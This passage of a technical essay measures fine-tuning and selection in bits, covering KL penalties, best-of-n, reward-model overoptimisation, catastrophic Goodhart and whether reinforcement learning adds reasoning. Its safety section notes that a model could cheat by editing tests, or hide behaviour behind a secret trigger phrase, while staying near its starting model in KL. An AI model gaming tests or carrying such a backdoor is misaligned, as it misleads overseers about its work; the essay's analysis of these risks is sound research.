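This research also casts doubt on the estimate for Pythia. In that estimate, the volume varies as the cutoff to the power of n/2, as expected if no direction were degenerate, but estimates of λ for other networks suggest many degenerate directions. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their own method caused the discrepancy, because a small sample of rays barely detects very flat directions.

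### How many bits a task needs

The same kind of count can describe a task. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, ask how many bits it takes to specify a model that generalises well. Inductive bias means the built-in assumptions that make a learner prefer some solutions when the data allow several. They define the amount that a task requires as

I(ε) = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε)

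where the probability is for a model drawn from a chosen distribution, over what they call a hypothesis space. Their distributions aim to include only models that already fit the training data. The bits therefore measure what a learner still needs in order to generalise, after using the data.

The study compared two hypothesis spaces. One is a very broad family of smooth functions, built with a Gaussian kernel. The other consists of neural networks with nine layers and 512 units per hidden layer, trained by gradient descent from different random weights.

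Random models rarely reach the target error, so they couldn't count successes directly. They drew models, measured their test errors, fitted a curve to the distribution of errors, and used the curve to calculate the probability of reaching the target. These are their estimates in bits:

| Task | Kernel space | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (recognising digits) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
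| CIFAR-10 (recognising objects) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (recognising characters from one example) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

For the same target on MNIST, the kernel space requires 68 times as many bits as the neural networks. Boopathy and colleagues interpret such gaps as the inductive bias that comes from choosing neural networks. The gap is much smaller for Omniglot, presumably because ordinary networks have no built-in way to compare a new character with the examples.

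A probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶⁸ is far too small to check by sampling. The estimate depends on the curve being accurate in its extreme tail, but the data come from the middle. Boopathy and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but the bound itself depends on how badly the curve fits, including in the tail. They also stopped the kernel calculation before it had converged, so some of the sampled models may not fit the training data exactly.

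They also measured the inductive bias of individual models, using each model's published error rate as the target. With neural networks as the hypothesis space, DenseNet, an image classifier, gets 7.2 bits on CIFAR-10 and 507.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Several simpler models get 0 bits because typical networks in the hypothesis space do better. A result of 0 bits means only that a model's error rate is unremarkable compared with trained networks, not that the model needed no training or design.

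### How the choice of weighting changes the count

Random initialisation removes some of this freedom because a real program uses a particular distribution. But developers choose that distribution, and different choices can produce equally good networks with different counts.

Suppose a weight must be within 0.01 of 1. This takes 7.7 bits of selection if the initialisation is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 7.4 bits if it is a uniform distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. A difference of 0.25 bits per weight would add up to about 8 million bits for a network the size of Pythia 31M. If the weight must instead be within 0.01 of 3, it takes 13.5 bits under the bell curve. Under the uniform distribution, which stops at about 1.73, it takes infinitely many bits, even though gradient descent can easily move a weight from 1.73 to 3.

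A uniform weighting with no limits causes the opposite problem, because it can give the region infinite volume. This happens in the digit experiment, where some pixels were never used in any test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the measured behaviour. Under a bell curve, each such weight adds 0 bits.

A wider distribution can add bits for every weight, as in the earlier example of weights that range from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1. At the other extreme, if a developer starts every weight at zero, the reference contains only one network, and any better network gets infinitely many bits.

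Counting functions instead of weight settings removes part of the problem. Mingard and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the initialisation barely affect the probability of each function, at least for networks built from ReLUs, which are units that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a network has no added constants and classifies by whether its output is positive, multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes a label. Each function's probability then stays exactly the same when the bell curve used to draw the weights is made wider or narrower.

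Rescaling the weights of a single ReLU network can change the local volume around it without changing its function. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Dinh and others, who showed that such rescaling can make the network's surroundings look much flatter or sharper. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves the unit's effect unchanged. But it multiplies the uniform volume of the surrounding region by 10⁹⁰, which lowers the measured selection by about 299 bits.

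Renumbering the hidden units matters less. In Mingard and colleagues' main network, each layer of 1,024 units can be reordered in 1,024! ways. If the regions around the reordered copies don't overlap, counting all of them instead of one lowers the estimate by about 17,500 bits. That is far more than the 10 bits for choosing the best of 1,024 seeds, but it is a small part of the total for more than a million weights if each takes anything like 39 bits. This correction is easy to calculate, but nobody knows how much volume lies in similar networks that are not related by such a symmetry.

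The architecture also changes the number of bits. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, to a network that classifies images of clothing. This raised the probability of the lowest-error function they found, both under random draws and after training, so reaching that function takes fewer bits. There may be no simple rule for how much an architecture contributes. Alexander and colleagues conclude from their proofs that whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise may depend on subtle relations between its width and depth.

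Random weights are a poor baseline for measuring small changes to a pretrained model. If a short fine-tuning run applied 20 bits of selection relative to its starting model, the effect would be too small to detect against Pythia's 1.2 billion bits measured from random initialisation. Given the measured relation between cutoff and volume, changing the cutoff by one part in a million would also shift that total by about 20 bits.

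Fine-tuning can even lower the count. If it makes a language model give the same answer to every question, the model's behaviour becomes much simpler and probably less rare among random networks. Subtracting the earlier count from the later one would then give a negative number of bits, although fine-tuning has completely changed the model's behaviour.

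## The starting model as the reference: KL divergence in fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually compare its answers with those of the starting model, rather than comparing it with random networks, and measure the difference as a KL divergence. The candidates are then possible answers to a prompt instead of networks, and the weight of each answer is its probability under the starting model.

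The divergence is much easier to estimate than the rarity of a network. The usual method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to sample an answer from the model in training, add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens under each model, and subtract the starting model's total from the total for the model in training. If the totals are −45 nats for the starting model and −40 for the model in training, the difference is 5 nats. The estimate is the average difference over many sampled answers.

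Lambert writes that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as of 2026, use this quantity as a penalty. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained‖starting)

where β sets how much each nat costs. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. With β = 0.2, the optimal model answers correctly 60% of the time and has a divergence of 3.0 bits from the starting model. With β = 0.1, it answers correctly 99.6% of the time and the divergence is 6.6 bits. The optimal model differs from the starting model only in how often it gives each answer, so it never gives an answer that the starting model could not.

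### Keeping the best of n answers

Best-of-n selects among answers without changing the network at all, and its KL divergence has a simple formula. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. If ties never happen, the rank of a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a random answer. The KL divergence is the average log of that ratio:

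KL = average of [log n + (n − 1) log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the winner.

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits, whereas keeping 1 of 64 takes 6 bits by the halving definition. The 6 bits measure how many draws the developer threw away, while the KL divergence compares the winner with the starting model's usual answers. The divergence is smaller because the winner is not always in the top 1/64 of what the starting model can produce. There is a 36% chance that none of the 64 draws is. A method that always gave an answer from that top 1/64, in the starting model's own proportions, would have a divergence of exactly 6 bits.

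A developer who keeps one of the 64 answers at random still discards 63, which is 6 bits, but the KL divergence is zero because the kept answer is an ordinary answer from the starting model.

Yudkowsky's optimisation power, another measure, averages 6.8 bits for the best of 64 samples because an occasional very lucky sample raises the average.

| n | Bits to keep 1 of n | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | Average optimisation power (bits) |
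|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 16.7 |

The formula depends on n but not on the score, so keeping the answer that comes last in alphabetical order gives the same divergence as keeping the most helpful one.

Many papers treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for language models. The derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, but a language model has a finite number of possible answers and can draw the same one twice. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n then gives the better answer almost every time. The true divergence can never exceed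 1 bit, but the formula gives 4.6 bits for n = 64 and grows without limit as n increases.

The error is small when repeats are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats if every answer has a probability below about 1 in 800,000. Essays and long solutions should easily meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers won't. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 100, the true divergence levels off at 6.6 bits as n grows, while the formula gives 11.8 bits at n = 10,000.

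### Gold and proxy rewards

The best-known use of these numbers is the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels of a large gold one. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had from 3 million to 3 billion. The language models came from the GPT-3 family, so they are old by now. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats and found that these curves fitted the gold score:

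best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient above. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 4 nats, return to its starting value at 16 nats, and keep falling. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where the slope is infinite.

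Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the result when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 human-style comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence.

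In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same rise or fall in the gold score, so equal divergence did not mean equal optimisation. The divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, so reaching 50 nats would take about 10²² answers. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each step starts from the model that the last step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. The proxy score, which training directly optimises, may therefore be a better scale than KL for comparing methods.

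"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward model's score at any given divergence from the starting model, and instead acted like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to direct alignment methods, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with no separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

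Aouad and colleagues asked how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of data. Their limit on the average gain from K nats was σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. For the 3.17 nats of best-of-64 this is 2.5σ, and choosing the best of 64 with perfect scoring achieves about 2.3σ, so best-of-n wastes little of its budget. With M human comparisons, of which a share p is relevant to a given prompt, the gain also can't exceed

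σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The budget should therefore grow with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, while a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors. On this account, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the score very well, but plain log M fitted almost as well. For their smallest proxy, the two explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, respectively. They used best-of-n and a re-weighting of sampled answers rather than reinforcement learning, where Gao and colleagues had found that KL behaves differently.

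### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely at its purpose, which is to keep a model in the region where its reward model is accurate. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise, as a bell curve is.

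If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then however high the target average reward and however small the KL limit, some model reaches the target within the limit. It does so by slightly more often giving an answer whose reward is far too high. For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An answer with a reward above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to 1 in 10,000 adds about 150 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed, the same divergence could add at most 0.08 standard deviations.

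If the error X is heavy-tailed and the true value V is light-tailed, the average reward can grow without limit while the answers become no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

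The theorem shows only that such models exist, and whether training finds one depends on how the training unfolds. But Kwa and colleagues think catastrophic Goodhart is likely in many cases where developers rely naively on KL to prevent it. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the developer caps the KL divergence, they think the answers will probably end up little better than the starting model's. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the rewards from one of them looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting, since producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

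This leaves the falling gold scores of 2022 unexplained, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, so that the answers a proxy overrates most are also bad. Even slight dependence can undo the gains from selection. In their example, a proxy makes errors only on mediocre answers, and its errors average zero at every level of true value. Selecting hard on this proxy picks overrated mediocre answers, so the true value ends up no better than average.

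A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is bounded, so it can't have a heavy tail. Developers now use such rewards widely for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In those fields, the main dispute about KL and selection is whether training adds anything to what the starting model could already do.

### Whether reinforcement learning only re-weights answers

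*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

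Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the first and lowers it to 0.01% on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. The trained model is far more useful, but it has nearly lost the starting model's solution to the second problem.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new kinds of reasoning. A trained model solved almost no problems that its starting model didn't also solve. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they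 checked this on only two problems.

A KL penalty may not preserve a model's range. In one result, adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Saying that a solution is "already in the starting model" has to mean that the model can find it within some number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If the starting model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, solving it every time takes 8 bits of selection among answers. If it solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts, that takes 10 bits. The dispute is therefore about whether training ever applies much more than about 10 bits to a single problem. Pass@k can't measure beyond the largest k that is practical to sample.

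In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and often does when given hundreds of attempts. They count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, with another language model as the judge. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its starting model at every k up to 1,024.

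They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time, and the model reasons correctly in 30% of attempts. GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is from the average for that problem. Attempts with correct reasoning then average about +1.0 and those with flawed reasoning about −0.4, so training makes correct reasoning more common. This is still re-weighting, since the explanation depends on the model already reasoning correctly some of the time.

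I find the objection about guessing only partly convincing. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning by hand for the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on an easy benchmark and 5 of 6 on a harder one. They also saw the same crossing curves in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every test. But the hand-checked sample is small, and Wen and colleagues cite another group's finding that a trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems up to k = 1,024.

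*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mechanism that would produce such a limit. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. When the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a set of eight attempts will all fail 97% of the time. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points.

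Their own method raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, briefly trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. This moves the limit, but the new solutions came partly from the teacher, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

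All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. At this scale, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards mostly applies a few bits of selection per problem to answers the starting model already gives, which can be enough to make a model that was usually wrong usually right.

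### KL and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one predicts how much worse. According to Lambert's summary, they fine-tuned models in several ways and found that a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in the loss of earlier abilities (R² = 0.96).

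They measured the divergence on prompts from the new task rather than the old ones. It is surprising that this works. It is also convenient, because a developer always has prompts for the new task but may not know which old abilities to test.

Many different models can do equally well on a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that, among these, reinforcement learning tends to produce ones close to the starting model in KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can produce ones much further away. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it can only strengthen what the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers that it might never have generated.

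The KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The usual penalty puts the trained model first, so it is large when training introduces answers that the starting model rarely gave. The measure of forgetting follows Garrabrant's proposal and puts the starting model first, which makes it large when the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model often gave. A model could therefore score low on the usual penalty even after losing many of the starting model's common answers.

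### How much protection a small KL gives

If the starting model is known to be safe, staying close to it ought to keep the trained model safe too. We can calculate how far this goes. Suppose the starting model does something harmful with probability q on some prompt, and the trained model has a KL divergence of at most K from it on that prompt. The new probability p of the harmful act must satisfy

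p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

because sorting the answers into harmful and harmless ones can only lower the divergence. If q is one in a million, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows p to rise to about 1.2%, and the 3.17 nats of best-of-64 would allow 27%. At 13.8 nats, the model can do the harmful thing every time.

Best-of-64 itself is much safer than this. It can select a harmful answer only if that answer is among the 64 draws, so the answer's probability can't rise above 64 in a million. Two methods with the same divergence can therefore give very different protection. Best-of-n never makes any answer more than n times as likely, while a KL limit constrains only an average and so permits a huge increase for a few answers.

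A model that diverges from the starting model by 13.8 nats can also still write normal-looking text. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that divergence averages 0.014 nats per token, and every sentence could read like the starting model's. KL penalties are good at preventing gibberish, because gibberish is improbable at nearly every token, but they are much weaker against a bad plan in fluent prose. If the starting model cheats on a programming task once in 100 attempts, say by editing the tests, a model that cheats every time can diverge from it by as little as 4.6 nats.

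### Prompts, wording and rare inputs

A KL divergence for a whole model is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are chosen. A model fine-tuned on mathematics may have a large divergence on mathematics problems and almost none on requests for recipes. For the same model, averaging over equal numbers of both would give roughly half the divergence measured on mathematics problems alone.

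KL also counts changes that serve no goal. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the starting model chooses at random between two equally good synonyms, and the trained model always picks the same one. This adds 20 bits. If the starting model says a medicine is safe half the time and the trained model always says it is, that adds 1 bit. Longer answers have more places for changes like the synonyms, so their divergence tends to be larger even if nothing important has changed. Garrabrant's measure would leave out the synonyms, but it requires someone to say which outcomes are better.

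A small average divergence can hide a large change on rare prompts. Suppose training changes a model's behaviour on only 1 prompt in 100,000, and on that prompt the model now always gives an answer that the starting model would have given with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. The divergence on that prompt is 100 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.001 nats. If a secret phrase triggers the new behaviour and none of the test prompts contains it, the measured divergence is exactly zero. A developer could measure the largest divergence on any prompt instead of the average, but would still have to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

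## Information in the training signal and in the weights

The amount of information a training signal can provide to a model and the length of the message needed to describe what the model has learned are also measured in bits, and neither seems to require a list of candidates. Researchers have used both to argue about what reinforcement learning can and can't do.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

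Suppose a model attempts a task and a program marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. If the model passes with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, a pass and a fail each carry 1 bit, which is the highest possible average. At 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 of every 100 attempts fail and carry only 0.014 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. If a model always fails or always passes, the results carry no information.

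In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares marking a model's guesses right or wrong with supervised learning. If the correct answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000, seeing the answer provides 16.6 bits of information, while marking the model's own guess provides about 0.0002 bits on average. Patel also argues that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute, so a model spends most of its training at success rates where marks provide almost no information.

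His graph shows reinforcement learning providing more information once the success rate passes 50%, but it compares the average information from learning whether an answer is right with the surprise of one particular answer. Seeing the right token always reveals at least as much as learning whether one guess was right. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right token provides 1.49 bits on average, while learning whether the most likely token is right provides 1 bit.

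A gradient step changes every weight in the model, so it may seem odd that it could carry only one bit. Thinking Machines answers this for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest of them, the update from one attempt is

G = S × A

S is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely. A is the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. Once we know the model and the training history, S depends only on what the model wrote, so the reward function affects the update only through A. Therefore

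I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

where R is the unknown reward function, I is mutual information (the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another) and H(A) is the average information in the advantage. If the advantage can take only B different values, the limit is log₂ B bits per attempt, however large the model is.

Thinking Machines warns that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could get much more information from each attempt.

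### How small an update can be

If the marks carry so little, a small update should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines trained its 3-million-parameter add-on with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix W:

new W = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scale, and the rank is the number of columns in B. The adapter (the trained add-on) had rank 1, the lowest possible, yet did as well as training all 8 billion weights of a Llama model. In supervised learning, low-rank adapters learned more slowly once the dataset exceeded their capacity. The company also predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. At no more than one bit per attempt, those 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3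 million bits.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took the main directions of each frozen weight matrix, mixed them using fixed random matrices, and trained only a few multipliers, which many layers can share. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with 13 multipliers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. The model scored 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 multipliers, the scores were 95% and 84%.

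The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so training the 13 multipliers could have added 15 points or about 3. A separate test on harder problems is more convincing. The average score over six benchmarks was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 multipliers, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained, although the first and last figures come from another group's evaluation.

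The GSM8K training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. At no more than one bit per attempt, these 90,000 attempts could supply at most 90,000 bits, which is over 400 times what the update could store. The one-bit limit therefore holds but greatly overstates how much information the model kept.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

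*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives an example of a small change. A base model solved 41.7% of problems on a single attempt, and its version after reinforcement learning solved 75.1%. In 99% of the trained model's answers, the first blank line was followed by "Okay". When the researchers forced the base model to use this cue, it solved 77.7%. The base model also scored 77.7% when it continued openings written by the trained model, but the trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued openings written by the base model. Naming one token out of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so a very short instruction raised the base model's accuracy at least as much as the training did.

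Other results support this. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an adapter with under 0.5% of a model's parameters learned to imitate a reinforcement-trained model from 100 problems and matched its accuracy. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) studied steering vectors in image generators. These vectors are fixed lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Training them alone with reinforcement learning gave more than the full gain. But when the task was to draw fictional people the model had never seen, supervised training of steering vectors gave only 68% to 83% of the gain from larger adapters. A new face is information the model doesn't already have, so it is not surprising that learning one takes more parameters.

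*Structure Over Scale* (2026), however, found that LoRA's performance in reinforcement learning was stable at low ranks and collapsed abruptly at high ones. In a 2026 student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested the link between information and capacity more directly by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with one reward per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in all three cases, and he concluded that the information in the reward doesn't determine how large an adapter needs to be.

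I don't think the experiment can show this. Each run had only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or up to 2.5 million per-token rewards. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about a million parameters and could store about 2 million bits, since earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Rewards for neighbouring tokens probably carry much of the same information, so even the densest reward may never have filled the smallest adapter's capacity.

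### Is reinforcement learning short of information?

In the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the low rate matters a great deal. He estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits late in pretraining. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a grade receives less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent that writes a million tokens receives less than a millionth of a bit per token. The pretraining rate is at least 30,000 times the first of these rates and 3 million times the second.

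Ord checks the figure for pretraining against GPT-4. He assumes a trillion parameters, about 30 bits per parameter, and 10 trillion training tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. But this counts the memory the weights occupy. If each parameter can hold only 2 bits of information, the capacity is 0.2 bits per token, which weakens the check. The gap between the two kinds of training would still be very large.

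He guesses that reinforcement learning can still teach a narrow skill in great depth, but will produce fewer unexpected abilities in areas where nobody trained the model. He also notes that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. Rewarding partial success could raise the limit, to 32 bits if the reward is a 32-bit number, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few of those bits.

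*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* replies that nearly all the information in pretraining is irrelevant to solving tasks. Predicting the exact wording of a text rarely helps a model solve a task, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on success. As evidence, the essay compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, which works less well even though it provides a signal at every token. The essay is explicitly speculative and gives no measurements, but Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. In their account, a model trained with supervised learning has to store both the useful and the irrelevant details of an example because nothing distinguishes them.

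The essay agrees with the other side that reinforcement learning can't teach a model language from scratch, and that developers first have to raise the success rate by other means. The important quantity is the number of bits the task still requires. For the problem that a starting model solves once in 256 attempts, solving it every time took 8 bits of selection among answers. Each attempt provides only 0.037 bits of information on average, but 256 attempts provide 9.4. Selection and information are different quantities, so one can't simply subtract them, but comparing them helps explain how a weak signal can be enough.

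### The same question about natural selection

Biologists began calculating limits of this kind in the 1950s. In 1957, J. B. S. Haldane asked how many selective deaths it takes for a population to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a short derivation. Let a fraction p of the population carry the better version, and let s be its small fitness advantage.

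1. Average fitness falls short of the best possible by about s(1 − p) in each generation.
2. The fraction p grows by about sp(1 − p) in each generation.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives a shortfall of 1/p for each unit of growth in p.
4. Adding this up from the starting fraction p₀ to 1 gives a total cost of −ln p₀ nats.

The advantage s cancels out of the total, because stronger selection removes more of the population each generation but finishes sooner. If 1 in 1,024 individuals carries the better version at the start, the total is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, the same as for keeping the best of 1,024 seeds. Sexual reproduction and dominance change the formula somewhat. Haldane took 30 as a typical total for real populations and supposed that selection could remove about 10% of each generation, so one replacement would take about 300 generations.

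In 1961 Motoo Kimura converted Haldane's cost into a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian. In 1968 he estimated that mammals replace parts of their DNA far faster than Haldane's limit allows, and argued that most of these changes must be neutral, spreading by chance instead of selection.

In 1995, Robert Worden derived another speed limit, on how fast the genetic information expressed in an organism's body and behaviour can increase. He put the limit at a few bits per generation for a whole species, and usually a small fraction of a bit per generation for any single feature.

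David MacKay showed in his 2003 textbook that recombination, which mixes the parents' genes, can make a population gain information much faster. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. A population gains about one bit per generation without recombination, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

For example, suppose G is 10,000 and 75% of positions are good. The number of good positions has a standard deviation of about 43 across individuals. If only the fitter half reproduces, the average number of good positions rises by about 35. Once recombination has mixed the positions thoroughly, the population's KL divergence from random genomes has grown by about 55 bits.

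Keeping half of the population is only 1 bit of selection, measured relative to the survivors' own generation. The 55 bits are measured for the population relative to random genomes, so both figures are right. MacKay's result also weakens Kimura's argument from substitutional load, since it shows that selection can improve many positions at once.

In 2022, Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik made the reference explicit by comparing an evolving population with a neutral one, which has the same mutation, recombination and random drift but no selection. They measure information as the KL divergence between the two populations' distributions of gene frequencies. They prove that it can't grow faster than the population size times the cost of selection, whatever form the selection takes. The mutation rate and the population size determine the neutral population, so a biologist can specify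 it without deciding what evolution might have produced.

Reinforcement learning has a similar neutral case. A developer could repeat a run but mark the answers at random, with a pass rate on each problem equal to the model's current success rate, p. The models produced this way form a well-defined reference distribution. Relative to it, each real attempt adds at most H(p) bits of selection on average. H(p) is never more than 1, so 320,000 attempts can apply at most 320,000 bits. The reference distribution differs from the starting model because random marks still change the weights, just as drift changes a neutral population.

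### How many bits it takes to describe a model

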